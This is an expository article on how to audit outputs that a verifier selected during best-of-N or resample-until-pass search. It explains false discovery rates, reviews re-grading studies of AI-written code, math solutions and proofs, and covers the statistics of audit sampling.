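# Auditing search-selected outputs with human experts or stronger grader models

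## Search, verifiers and why selected outputs need a second grading

A language model gives different answers to the same question from one run to the next. Developers take advantage of this by having the model generate many candidate answers to a problem and letting an automatic check, the verifier, pick the one to keep. Some of the kept answers are wrong in ways that the verifier cannot detect. To estimate how many, auditors have a more reliable grader check the kept answers again, for instance a mathematician who reads each proof line by line.

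The errors spread when selected outputs are reused. Developers routinely use selected answers as training data, as Dorner, Chen and colleagues note in *ROC-n-reroll* (2025). Mathematics agents store accepted lemmas and build on them, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) warns that if the verifier is weak, false lemmas accumulate until they ruin the run.

### How a search picks an answer

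In best-of-N sampling, the system draws N candidates from the model, the verifier scores each one, and the system submits the candidate with the highest score. N is the search width. This procedure always yields an answer, even when all N candidates are wrong. Resampling until acceptance, also known as rejection sampling, needs only a yes or no from the verifier. The system draws candidates one at a time until the verifier accepts one or the budget runs out. A selected output is the candidate that either procedure keeps.

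Working systems combine tests with scoring models. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, solved 77.2% of the 500 software problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified with one attempt at each. The score rose to 82% with a search. According to R&D World, the company sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded every patch that broke the visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest.

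Search improves the odds of finding a right answer. If 1% of a model's candidates on a problem are right, a hundred independent draws contain at least one right answer 63% of the time. But the system submits only one answer, so success also depends on the verifier picking a right one.

The word "verifier" covers several different kinds of checker. For mathematics problems with a known final answer, it can be a short program that does answer matching, which means extracting the candidate's answer and comparing it with the reference. For code, the usual verifier is a suite of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and check the results. A reward model is a neural network trained to predict correctness. An outcome reward model scores the complete solution, while a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. A model judge is a language model instructed to read a solution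 and give a verdict. Google DeepMind's (2026) mathematics research agent, Aletheia, includes a judge that looks for flaws in candidate solutions.

These checks err in different directions. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) found that answer matchers mostly err by rejecting right answers in unexpected formats, while test suites tend to pass wrong programs and model judges lean towards acceptance, with exceptions in each case. A wrong rejection usually means the system has to draw another output, but a wrong acceptance, or false positive, can end the search with a wrong output selected.

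What counts as wrong depends on the second grader's standard. Answer matching cannot detect bad reasoning that reaches the right number. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) classed such solutions as false positives and had people check the steps to find them. Somebody who needs only the number would accept the same solutions. An audit has to set its standard before grading starts, because otherwise its error rate has no definite meaning.

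### Two error rates that come apart

The false-acceptance rate is the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong candidate, measured by collecting wrong candidates and counting how many pass. The false discovery rate, which is the one that directly affects users of the system, is the share of selected outputs that are wrong. Measuring it requires collecting selected outputs and counting the wrong ones.

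The literature uses "false positive rate" for both the false-acceptance rate and the false discovery rate. Dorner and colleagues use it for the false-acceptance rate, which is the standard meaning in statistics. Wang and colleagues use it for a false discovery rate, the share of answers with a matching final result that rest on faulty reasoning. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) also uses it for a false discovery rate, reporting an "FPR" of about 0.27 for 8 failures among 30 runs that human annotators had labelled successful.

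Bayes' rule connects the two. Let p be the share of the model's candidates on a problem that are right, t the chance that the verifier accepts a right candidate, and f the false-acceptance rate. An accepted candidate is then wrong with probability

f(1 − p) / [tp + f(1 − p)].

The verifier's quality determines t and f, but p matters just as much, and p depends on the model and the problem.

Suppose a set of 1,000 problems is half easy and half hard. On the easy problems 80% of candidates are right, and on the hard ones 1% are. The verifier accepts 90% of right candidates and 5% of wrong ones on both kinds of problem. With one draw per problem, it accepts 360 right candidates and 5 wrong ones from the easy half, and 4 or 5 right candidates and about 25 wrong ones from the hard half. In all, it accepts 394 candidates, of which 30 are wrong, so the false discovery rate is 7.5%.

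If the system instead resamples until something passes, every problem ends with an accepted answer. That answer is wrong 1.4% of the time on easy problems and 85% of the time on hard ones. The rate is so high on hard problems because each draw has a 4.95% chance (0.99 × 0.05) of producing a wrong answer that passes, but only a 0.9% chance (0.01 × 0.90) of producing a right one that passes. The easy and hard halves now contribute 500 answers each, so the overall false discovery rate is about 43%.

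More draws raise the error rate among accepted answers because a larger share of those answers comes from hard problems. With one draw, hard problems supply 29 of the 394 accepted answers; with unlimited draws, they supply half. Easy problems finish after 1.4 draws on average and drop out, while hard ones take 17. A wrong candidate still has a 5% chance of passing on every draw, and an accepted answer still has a 1.4% chance of being wrong on an easy problem and an 85% chance on a hard one, whether it was accepted at the first draw or the fiftieth. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, give the same explanation for what they observed in code.

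For budgets in between, the chance that at least one of N draws passes is 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s is the probability that a single draw passes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves a more general form of this formula.

| Draws allowed per problem | Problems with an accepted answer (of 1,000) | Wrong answers among them | False discovery rate | False-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
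| 1 | 394 | 30 | 7.5% | 5% |
| 4 | 604 | 97 | 16.1% | 5% |
| 16 | 809 | 269 | 33.2% | 5% |
| 64 | 989 | 421 | 42.5% | 5% |
| Unlimited | 1,000 | 430 | 43.0% | 5% |

The search raises the number of right answers from about 364 to 570, but most of that gain comes in the first 16 draws. Going from 16 draws to an unlimited number adds about 29 right answers and 161 wrong ones.

The numbers in the example are invented, but the assumption of a fixed 5% false-acceptance rate has some support. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 language models as judges and found no clear trend between the difficulty of a problem and the chance that a judge rejects a wrong answer. The chance that a judge accepts a right answer did fall on harder problems, which raises the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier in the example accepted only half of the right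 candidates on the hard problems, 91% of the answers it accepted there would be wrong. In a related result, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mining or Synthesis?* that, with a fixed false-acceptance rate, an answer that passes only after many attempts is more likely to be a false positive than one that passes early.

### Why the verifier's own scores do not reveal this

A yes-or-no verifier gives every selected output the same verdict. The pass rate is a little more informative. Only 5.85% of candidates pass on the hard problems, so a developer who needs 17 draws to get a pass has reason to suspect the output that passed.

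A low pass rate is grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't establish the error rate because it can have more than one explanation. If 6.5% of the candidates on those problems were right, and the verifier accepted 90% of the right ones and none of the wrong ones, the pass rate would again be 5.85%. Every accepted answer would then be right, whereas 85% of them are wrong in the example. The verifier's logs would look alike in both cases however long the system ran, so telling the cases apart takes information from outside the verifier.

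Numerical scores have a similar weakness. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Iyengar, 2026) models best-of-N using two score distributions, one for correct candidates and one for incorrect ones. As N grows, only the upper ends of the distributions matter. The paper shows that when scores are discrete, the chance that the submitted answer is correct approaches the share of correct candidates among those with the top score.

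Even with a strict verifier, most of the candidates that get the top mark can be wrong. Suppose a reward model gives its top mark to 30% of right candidates and only 0.5% of wrong ones. On a problem where 1% of candidates are right, about 3 in 1,000 candidates will be right with the top mark, and about 5 in 1,000 will be wrong with the top mark. A wide enough search will nearly always find a candidate with the top mark, but 62% of the time the one it submits will be wrong, with the same score as a right one.

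Developers can calibrate scores, adjusting them so that, for example, about 90% of answers scored 0.9 are correct. This requires outside labels showing which answers are correct. Scores that are calibrated across all candidates may still be miscalibrated for the selected answers, which are an unrepresentative sample. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) includes a separate calibration measure for the answers that best-of-N selects.

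### Why accuracy on ordinary outputs is a poor guide

A verifier can have high accuracy on a standard test set even when most of the candidates it accepts are wrong. In the worked example, the verifier gives the correct verdict on 91% of candidates for easy problems and 95% for hard ones, yet 85% of the candidates it accepts for hard problems are wrong. Wrong candidates are so common among hard problems that "no" is nearly always the correct verdict. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that where valid solutions are rare, even a verifier that rejects everything scores high on accuracy.

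Test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong outputs can also make a verifier look more reliable than it would be on problems where right outputs are rare. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports an audit of 200 outputs, half of them right, in which human graders worked blind. The verifier had accepted 2% of the wrong outputs and rejected 2% of the right ones, so 2% of the outputs it accepted were wrong. On problems where 1% of candidates are right, the same two error rates would make 67% of its accepted outputs wrong.

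Even this calculation assumes that the verifier's error rates on the test set carry over to the search, and they may not. Gupta and Joshi point out that nearly all published rates come from fixed sets of outputs. Zhou and colleagues found that judges catch strong models' errors less often than weak models' errors, so a false-acceptance rate measured on last year's model is probably too low for this year's.

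Search width also matters. Dorner and colleagues prove that verifiers with identical results in a narrow search can perform very differently in a wide one. A narrow search depends on how a verifier sorts most of the candidates, while a wide search depends on how it behaves at its strictest thresholds, and performance on one is weak evidence of performance on the other. A developer who wants to know the error rate of selected outputs therefore has to measure it on outputs selected at the search width actually used.

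### Who does the second grading

To estimate the false discovery rate, an auditor grades a sample of the selected outputs and calculates the share that fail, with some statistical correction.

The auditor may be a domain expert, who can follow an argument that no reference answer covers and notice when a solution answers a slightly different question from the one asked. It may also be a stronger model or one with a more elaborate procedure, as in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, where a model-based verifier re-grades runs that the built-in checks of three benchmarks have already judged. For code, the auditor is often a stricter test suite. In one condition of *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026), a benchmark's public tests select programs, and the public and private tests together determine whether they are correct. A larger suite takes little compute and produces the same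 result every time, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong.

Any auditor needs something that the verifier lacks. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would have missed the errors they found if the same tests had both selected and graded the programs.

Disagreement between experts limits what an audit can establish. In the audit of 200 outputs, the two annotators at first differed on 4% of cases, twice the share on which the verifier proved to be wrong, so the result depended on how they resolved their differences. An auditor can also share the verifier's mistakes. Model judges tend to accept the same plausible wrong answers, so when one model judge audits another, it reports fewer errors than there are.

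Expert grading is also costly. On the hard problems in the worked example, an expert would read six or seven accepted answers for every correct one. Nie and colleagues observe that models can produce candidates faster than experts can review them, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes verification as the step that has become expensive.

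## What re-grading has found in mathematics and code

When experts or stricter tests re-grade the outputs that a verifier accepted, the share that fails ranges from zero to more than two thirds. Differences between verifiers explain only part of that spread. Harder problems raise the share, as Bayes' rule predicts, and so do stricter standards. Some auditors reject only incorrect results, others also reject correct results that rest on bad arguments, and others reject any result they would not use.

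### Programs that passed the tests

In 2024, Stroebl and colleagues audited model-written programs with longer test suites. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two older benchmarks of short programming tasks with a few unit tests each, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which keep the tasks and add many more tests. For each model, they collected at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, kept those that passed the original tests, and ran them through the longer suites. They counted a program as a false positive if it passed the original tests but failed the longer suite.

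The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that failed the longer suite. The relationship was close to linear across model families, including Cohere's Command models, Meta's Llama 3.1 models and OpenAI's GPT-4o. A system that resamples until a program passes can at best match the model's accuracy among its passing programs. For many of the weaker models, that accuracy was below GPT-4o's with one attempt, so no amount of extra sampling would let them match it.

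Much of the problem came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis, and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the original tests were correct.

The longer suites had faults of their own. The researchers dropped 28 MBPP tasks because every program that passed the original tests, from every model, failed the longer suite. The main cause was a bug in how the longer suite compared large numbers. If they had kept those tasks, they would have counted this bug as hundreds of verifier errors. They dropped another 43 tasks across the two benchmarks because some programs passed the longer suite but failed the original one, which should be impossible if the longer suite is stricter.

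They also read ten of the false positives by hand. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but converted decimals to whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers. Another failed on an empty list. Some were correct but too slow for the larger inputs. A few of these verdicts are debatable, because the task descriptions often don't specify how to handle unusual inputs. On one task, programs failed because they raised an error when given an empty list, while the longer test suite required them to return an empty list.

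Stroebl and colleagues calculated how long a search should run by scoring its outcome. A correct program earned 1 point, a false positive lost points, and a search that found no passing program scored 0. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even though the calculation did not penalize computing time. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero attempts, meaning the model was not worth using.

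A simplified version of their model shows why the limit is so low. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, they estimated that 58% of tasks are easy, with 87% of Llama's programs correct, and 42% are hard, with 13% correct. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table shows the expected result of each further attempt if all earlier attempts failed the tests.

| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Chance that a correct program passes | Chance that a wrong program passes | Highest penalty at which the attempt pays |
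|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 55.9% | 11.0% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 83% | 25.7% | 18.6% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 97% | 15.2% | 21.2% | 0.7 |

A task that reaches a third attempt is almost certainly hard, and a wrong program is then more likely to pass than a correct one. The system should make at most two attempts if the harm from a bug equals the benefit of a correct program, and only one if the harm is four times the benefit.

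The false discovery rate of Llama 3.1 70B climbed steeply with the number of attempts, while the rates of the Code Llama and Command models rose slowly. The slower rise makes longer searches worthwhile for those models when the penalty for a false discovery is low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

False-positive counts from re-grading with a longer test suite are probably too low, because a program can pass the longer suite and still be wrong. SWE-bench asks AI tools to fix reported problems in open-source projects and runs tests on each patch. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) used a tool called PatchDiff to flag passing patches that behaved differently from the developers' own fix. The researchers inspected 30% of the flagged patches by hand and found 22 that were incorrect. Extrapolating from these, they estimated that 11.0% of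 passing patches are wrong and that the tools' scores were 6.4 percentage points too high on average. Running all of the developers' tests would have caught only half of the 22 incorrect patches.

### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Wang and colleagues looked for faulty reasoning behind matching answers in solutions written by six open models from the Llama and Qwen2.5-Math families. The problems came from three sets of increasing difficulty: MATH, which draws on high-school competitions; AIME, a harder American competition; and Omni-MATH, which is olympiad-level.

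The researchers selected solutions in several ways, including best-of-N with an outcome reward model and weighted voting. Weighted voting adds up the reward scores of all candidates that reach the same final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. The annotators then read the highest-scoring solution that gave that answer. The researchers also used two forms of tree search, one of which was Monte Carlo tree search. In tree search, a process reward model scores partial solutions and the system continues from the promising ones.

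Where the final answer matched the reference, annotators went through the selected solution step by step and looked for four kinds of error:

- A jump in reasoning leaves out steps that the answer depends on. On one AIME problem, a Llama model wrote seven headings such as "Simplify the formula", did none of the work under them, and then gave the correct answer.
- A logical error is, for example, an assumption without grounds or a misapplied theorem. Asked for the largest possible value of an expression, a Qwen model assumed convenient values at three points and got 17, which is right, without showing that no other choice gives more.
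- A calculation error is a mistake in arithmetic or algebra. One solution put the sum of two cube roots and 1 at about 3.32. The true value is about 3.85, but the problem needed only the whole-number part.
- A conceptual error is a misunderstanding of the problem or of a mathematical idea. One model misread the definition of a "superfactorial", a huge tower of powers, and worked with a much shorter tower. The last digit is 6 in both cases.

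The annotators could overlook minor errors that did not affect the answer. They still counted the cube-root mistake, which did not affect the answer, so they must have used some judgement in deciding which errors were minor.

Accuracy rose with N for most methods, both by answer matching and by the annotators' reading, but the gap between the two persisted. The share of matching answers with faulty reasoning was higher on harder problem sets, and on AIME it was higher for general-purpose models than for models trained on mathematics. The smallest Qwen mathematics model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a lower share than a Llama model with 70 billion, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors.

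The gap was much larger for pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of the N candidates has the right answer. Researchers often treat pass@N as the upper limit of what a search could achieve with a perfect verifier. On AIME, pass@N was far above best-of-N when graded by answer matching, but the two were much closer once the annotators had removed solutions with faulty reasoning. Many of the problems that seemed to need only a better verifier had no sound solution among the candidates.

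These results come from an older generation of models. Wang and colleagues did not test models that produce long chains of reasoning before answering, or searches that revise a solution over several rounds. Their human-graded samples were also small, with 90 AIME problems and 100 from each of the other sets.

Rao and colleagues ran a similar check in 2026 with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, and grouped the results by how many attempts the model needed to find a match. They sampled up to eight solutions per problem and accepted those whose final answer matched the reference. Three mathematics PhDs then graded 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups, without knowing which group a solution came from. They rejected 28% of the solutions where the first two attempts had produced one match and one miss, 35% where the first match came on the third or fourth attempt, and 49% where it came on the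 fifth to eighth.

The rise from 28% to 49% is too large to be chance in samples of this size, though the step from 28% to 35% could be. The overall rise supports the prediction that accepted answers get less reliable as the search gets longer. Each solution had only one grader, so the figures reflect that person's strictness or leniency. The answer key was also partly at fault. One problem asked for two values, a and b, but the reference solution gave only b.

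### Proofs of open problems

An open problem has no answer key, so the verifier has to judge the argument itself. The largest audit of this kind used problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom collects on a public website. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its agent Aletheia on all 700 problems that the site then listed as open (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). Aletheia's built-in judge marked 212 of the 700 responses as potentially correct.

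Human graders reviewed the 212 responses in stages. First, a team of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, worked quickly to eliminate wrong responses, accepting that some of their judgements would be unreliable. A smaller group of specialists then carefully checked the 27 remaining candidates and asked outside experts when a proof was correct but possibly not new.

| Outcome | Responses | Share of the 200 with a clear verdict |
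|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |
| Ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended | 12 | not included |

Judged by mathematical correctness, 137 of the 200 unambiguous responses were rejected, a false discovery rate of 68.5%. Including the 12 ambiguous responses puts the rate between 65% and 70%, depending on whether they are counted as correct or incorrect. The labels probably vary in quality, because only 27 responses reached the specialists. At least 36 of the 63 responses labelled technically correct, and most of the 137 rejections, appear to rest on the quick first pass.

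The same numbers give a lower bound on the judge's false-acceptance rate. Aletheia's responses were correct on at least 63 of the 700 problems, so they were wrong on at most 637. The judge accepted at least 137 wrong responses, or 21% of that maximum. Nobody graded the 488 responses that the judge rejected. Some of those may have been correct, so the true rate may be higher, and the audit cannot show how many correct proofs the judge rejected.

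The 50 responses that missed the intended question often gave trivial solutions. In some cases the website, or Erdős himself, had made the problem too easy by leaving out a condition or copying it wrongly. More often a technical term had two accepted meanings, and Aletheia used the wrong one because nobody had given it the site's conventions. For example, "convolution" refers to two different operations in number theory.

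These failures were hard to detect. Feng and colleagues found that checking a proof took less effort than finding out whether it answered the intended question and whether somebody had already published it. Their count of correct answers to intended questions fell substantially during this final investigation, and fell again when outside experts saw the solutions. On problem 75, about infinite graphs, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial problem, but outside experts then pointed out that the website had accurately copied the question from a paper in which Erdős had misstated it.

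Only five of the 13 successes seemed to be new, and three of those settled just part of a problem. In another five cases Aletheia had found an existing solution in the literature, and in the remaining three it had produced a proof that turned out to exist already. An earlier count had put the new solutions at nine. Feng and colleagues also tidied the proofs for publication and corrected minor inaccuracies, so "correct" in this audit means that the core argument held up.

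Later systems have done much better. In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) tested an agent in which one model writes a proof and a critic model looks for gaps. Because a critic may become too lenient after following a proof through many drafts, the system accepts a proof only after a fresh critic approves it. The researchers collected 30 open problems, mostly from mathematicians at ETH Zurich, and sent the results to the people who had posed them. Three runs crashed, and six of the remaining 27 outputs had not been reviewed when the paper appeared.

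Of the 21 reviewed outputs, 5 were complete solutions and 2 looked promising but needed checking. Eight made useful partial progress, 4 had no apparent errors but little substance, and 2 solved an easier problem than the one posed. No reviewer reported a false proof among the outputs that claimed to solve the stated problem.

This is not directly comparable with Aletheia's 68.5%. Many of the 21 outputs fell short of a complete solution, so not all of them had passed a verifier. The researchers also changed prompts and fixed bugs between runs in response to reviews. Fewer questions were misread, probably because a model screened every problem for missing or inaccurate statements and the researchers reworded problems where necessary with the mathematicians who had posed them. The reviewers knew what they had meant to ask, so they were well placed to notice a misreading.

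In FirstProof, a challenge with ten unpublished research problems, expert referees judged six of ProofCouncil's submissions correct, with at most minor revisions needed. They rejected another, which the critic had accepted, because a central claim was unproved and the cited papers did not support it. On a different problem, the critic objected to every version of the proof, but the referees accepted the final one.

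*QED* (2026) reports an audit with no false positives. QED is another system for proving open problems. Its verifier first compares the claim in the proof word by word with the original problem and rejects any difference, such as an added assumption or a weaker conclusion. It then looks up every citation to confirm that the source exists and contains the quoted result. It reads a proof line by line only if the proof passes these and other structural checks. In runs with GPT-5.5 as the verifier, it accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and specialists in the relevant fields accepted all 17.

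Finding no errors in a sample of 17 proofs is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false discovery rate of up to about 16%. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the system solved only 5 of the 18 research projects in the test, so several of the 17 proofs likely concern the same few problems. Still, if the verifier had Aletheia's error rate, 17 proofs that it passed would almost never all be correct.

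Re-grading gives similar results for competition problems, which are carefully worded. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), the search accepted an olympiad proof only if every model judge on a panel approved it. An independent jury gave the full 7 points to 23 of the 25 proofs accepted in one test, a false discovery rate of 8%. The strict rule suits this system because accepting a flawed proof ends the search on that problem, while a good proof that the panel rejects stays in the pool for refinement and can still become the final submission.

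Formal proof offers another way to reduce errors. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) recounts how OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On the same day, a group of mathematicians published a shorter version that they had checked themselves. In August, OpenAI released ten further results, each with a formal proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A Lean proof rules out gaps in the argument, but Feng and colleagues note that an expert still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended question.

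### Patches that maintainers would not merge

Auditors of software patches can also judge more than correctness. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published a study in March 2026 in which open-source maintainers reviewed AI patches as they would any other contribution. The patches addressed problems from SWE-bench Verified, which human reviewers had screened for quality. Four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, covered 95 of the problems between them.

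The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In METR's breakdown by model, 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. METR also had maintainers review a small set of patches that had failed, to check whether the tests were rejecting good work. The tests had done so on only 1 of 27 problems.

The maintainers did not know whether a patch came from a person or a model. They knew that the patches had passed automated tests, but they could not run tests themselves. METR asked them to accept each patch or request changes. It also asked them to ignore the usual requirement that a contribution include its own tests, a waiver that favoured the models.

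Maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore expressed each model's acceptance rate as a share of 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, the models' average score was 24.2 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests, compared with 34.9 points lower without the adjustment. Even after accounting for the maintainers' strictness with human work, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

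The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches failed at the core task because they did not fix the reported problem or the fix had bugs. Others fixed the problem but broke something else in the project. A third group worked but had poor code quality, for example because the patches were needlessly long or did not follow the project's conventions. The proportions varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core failures among its passing patches. Claude 4 Opus had more patches whose only fault was code quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

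To check whether the result depended on a strict yes-or-no decision, METR also asked how far each patch had progressed towards one the maintainer would merge, and counted any patch rated above 80% as a success. About 85% of the human patches reached that level, but the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests.

The gap appeared in all three projects, but its size varied from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so it is impossible to tell whether the project or the reviewer caused the larger gap. The 68% acceptance rate is based on only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

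METR gave several caveats about the result. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might fix many of the style problems, so the study does not show that the models could not write acceptable patches. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects. The study covers one benchmark and one way of running the models, with models from 2025 or earlier. METR also found what it called weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference mostly disappeared when it looked only at the leading model of each period.

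Epoch AI, the research group that supplied the model runs for METR's study, has since labeled SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark.

The models made only a single attempt. If they had searched by resampling until a patch passed, maintainers would probably have rejected a larger share.

### Which failures belong to the verifier

These audits count three kinds of results as failures: wrong results, correct results with flawed reasoning, and valid results that don't serve the intended purpose. The table groups the main findings by type of failure.

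| Audit | Wrong result | Right result, flawed reasoning | Valid result that misses the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroebl and colleagues | Programs that fail the longer test suite | Not examined | A few disputed cases, such as empty lists |
| Wang and colleagues, Rao and colleagues | Mostly excluded, because the final answer matched | Nearly all of the failures | Not examined separately |
| Feng and colleagues | 137 of 200, including any flawed proofs of true statements | Counted with the wrong results | 50 of 200 |
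| Schmitt and colleagues, open problems | None reported | None reported | 2 of 21 |
| METR | Core failures and broken code | Not examined | Poor code quality |

Accepting a wrong result is a verifier error under any interpretation, because test suites are meant to reject programs that do not work and proof judges are meant to reject invalid proofs. A flawed proof of a true statement also counts as a wrong result, because a proof's result is its reasoning.

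An answer matcher only compares final answers, so it works as intended when it accepts a correct number reached through flawed reasoning. But anyone who uses the solution to train another model or teach a student is relying on reasoning that the matcher never checked. For those uses, the 28% to 49% that Rao and colleagues measured is a false discovery rate.

Accepting a valid result that misses the problem's purpose is a verifier error only if the verifier had enough information to notice. When Erdős misstated his own problem, or when nobody told Aletheia which meaning of a term the website used, a perfect judge of proofs would have accepted the same solution. Those cases need a better problem statement. The two misread problems in ProofCouncil's test are closer to verifier errors, because the statements had been screened and the models still chose an unusual reading that made the task easier.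 Schmitt and colleagues point out that the critic shares the author's reading of the problem, so it is unlikely to object.

By the same reasoning, METR's 24-point gap overstates how often the tests were at fault. Unit tests cannot detect clumsy code and were not designed to, so only the core failures and the broken code count as test errors. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* puts the share of incorrect patches at 11.0%, which is closer to a measure of verifier error, although it comes from different tools and a different sample of patches. A company deciding whether to merge AI patches without review would still want the larger figure, because its engineers would have to deal with both clumsy code and bugs.

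## How an audit sample is turned into an error rate

Auditors first set the search width and the verifier, then list the selected outputs and draw a random sample from the list. Graders judge the sample without seeing scores or sources. Finally, the auditors calculate an error rate from the grades. Statistical methods can account for a small sample or an error-prone grader, but they can do little about an incomplete list or a hand-picked sample.

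### Drawing the sample and hiding the scores

Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) describe an audit of this kind in detail in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*. Their verifier has a language model review each mathematical solution eight times and accepts the solution only if no review finds an error. Before grading began, they froze the verifier's prompts and settings, the rule for combining the reviews, the solutions and the sampling procedure. Changing a prompt or threshold changes which outputs the verifier accepts, so developers who adjust the verifier after seeing the grades need a new sample.

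They also need a new sample if they change the search width, because a sample from a narrow search contains none of the answers that a wider search adds. In the earlier example with 1,000 problems, raising the limit from 4 draws per problem to 64 added 385 accepted answers, and 324 of them (84%) were wrong.

If the system resamples until acceptance, the old grades are still partly usable, because raising the limit from 4 draws to 64 doesn't change the answers accepted within the first four. Graders can sample the 385 added answers and average the two error rates, weighted by the number of answers in each group. This doesn't work for best-of-N, because raising N from 4 to 64 replaces nearly all of the selected outputs. Barring ties, the best-scoring of 64 candidates has only a 4 in 64 chance of being one of the first four.

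The audit sample has to be drawn at random. Suppose a system has 2,000 selected outputs, experts grade 200 of them, and 60 turn out to be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) works out the range of error rates that such grades alone allow. The 1,800 ungraded outputs could all be right or all be wrong, so the error rate could be anywhere from 3% to 93%. Only random sampling justifies expecting about 30% of the ungraded outputs to be wrong too, and that justification is lost if the grader picks short or suspicious proofs.

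Graders should not see the verifier's score, the model's name or the search width, since any of these could influence their verdict. Fang and colleagues hid all automatic verdicts and the model's identity, and showed graders the problem, a reference solution and the same text the verifier was given. Mixing in outputs that the verifier rejected also helps, because graders then can't assume, as METR's maintainers could, that an output has already passed a check.

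Some evidence from economics suggests that hiding information from an auditor can affect the verdicts. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) estimated the effect of remote work on pay from job postings that a language model had labelled as remote or not. To audit the labels, a person read 200 postings with the salary visible and later reread them with it hidden. The relationship between the person's verdicts and pay was about three times as steep when the salary was visible as when it was hidden. Farahat calls the difference suggestive because the sample was small.

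Hiding too much also causes errors. Farahat's first blind version deleted every sentence that mentioned pay, and in 6 to 12% of postings this also deleted the words that showed whether the job was remote. Deleting only the amounts solved the problem.

Graders also need a rule for unclear cases before they start. In Fang and colleagues' audit, solutions with only presentation flaws counted as right, and those with substantive errors counted as wrong. If a grader could not judge a solution, a third expert decided.

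### The simple estimate and its interval

If graders reject 60 of 200 randomly drawn outputs, the estimated false discovery rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 24% to 37%. The interval accounts for chance differences in which outputs are drawn. If many teams repeated the audit with fresh samples, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the interval's width requires grading about four times as many outputs.

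The length of the list has little effect on the margin of error unless the sample covers much of the list. If the 200 outputs come from a list of 400, the margin of error for that list shrinks by about 30%. If graders read the whole list, as they did with Aletheia's 212 responses, the error rate for that list has no sampling error, but an estimate for the system's future outputs still does.

A sample with no errors, such as QED's 17 proofs, still gives an upper limit on the false discovery rate. If the true rate is π, the chance of drawing 50 correct outputs in a row is (1 − π)^50. That chance falls to 5% when π is 5.8%, so the true rate could still be about 6% after a clean sample of 50. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same limit. Farahat applied this "rule of three" to 28,500 postings that the model had not marked as remote and that contained no keyword for remote work. Readers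 checked 336 of them and found no remote jobs, which limits the share of remote jobs to about 0.9%, or some 250 postings.

These calculations assume that the outputs are independent. But a list often contains several outputs for the same problem, from repeated runs or different models, and these tend to fail together, for example because the problem is ambiguous or its tests miss a common bug. Two hundred outputs on 50 problems therefore carry less information than 200 outputs on 200 problems.

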